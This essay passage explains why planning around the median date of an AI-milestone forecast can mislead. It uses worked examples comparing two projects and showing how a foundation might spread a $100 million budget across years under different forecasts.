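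Treating a forecast's median date as a deadline can lead to the wrong choice. In an invented example, the median date for a milestone is the end of 2028. A quick project is worth 6 units whenever the milestone arrives, while a slow one is worth 2 units if the milestone arrives by then and 12 if it arrives later. The slow project is better because it is worth 7 units on average. Someone who made this mistake would drop it, ignoring the 50% chance of a later arrival. The quick project becomes better only if the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 exceeds 60%.

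This example supports part of the campaigners' argument, since small changes in the forecast rarely matter. But large changes can matter, and a rise from 50% to 70% would make the quick project better. Others reply that the mistake is planning around a median, and that planning around the full distribution would produce more robust plans. They also think careful forecasts have helped persuade governments and others outside the field to take AI seriously.

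The reply is strongest for choices that every robust plan must include, such as when to spend a limited budget. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend over ten years on preparing for a milestone. Money spent in a given year helps only if the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of that year, and doubling a year's spending always adds the same benefit. The best plan is then to give each year a share of the money proportional to the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of that year.

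If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the foundation should spend about $50 million in the first year. If the chance is 10% a year, it should spend about $15 million. If the foundation follows the faster forecast and the slower one is right, it will have too little left for later years. In the opposite case, most of the money would probably be unspent when the milestone arrives. Moving the milestone by a few months within a year would hardly change either plan.

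A foundation that gives the two forecasts equal weight should spend about $23 million in the first year. This is less than the $33 million halfway between the two plans, because the slower forecast likely means many more years to pay for.
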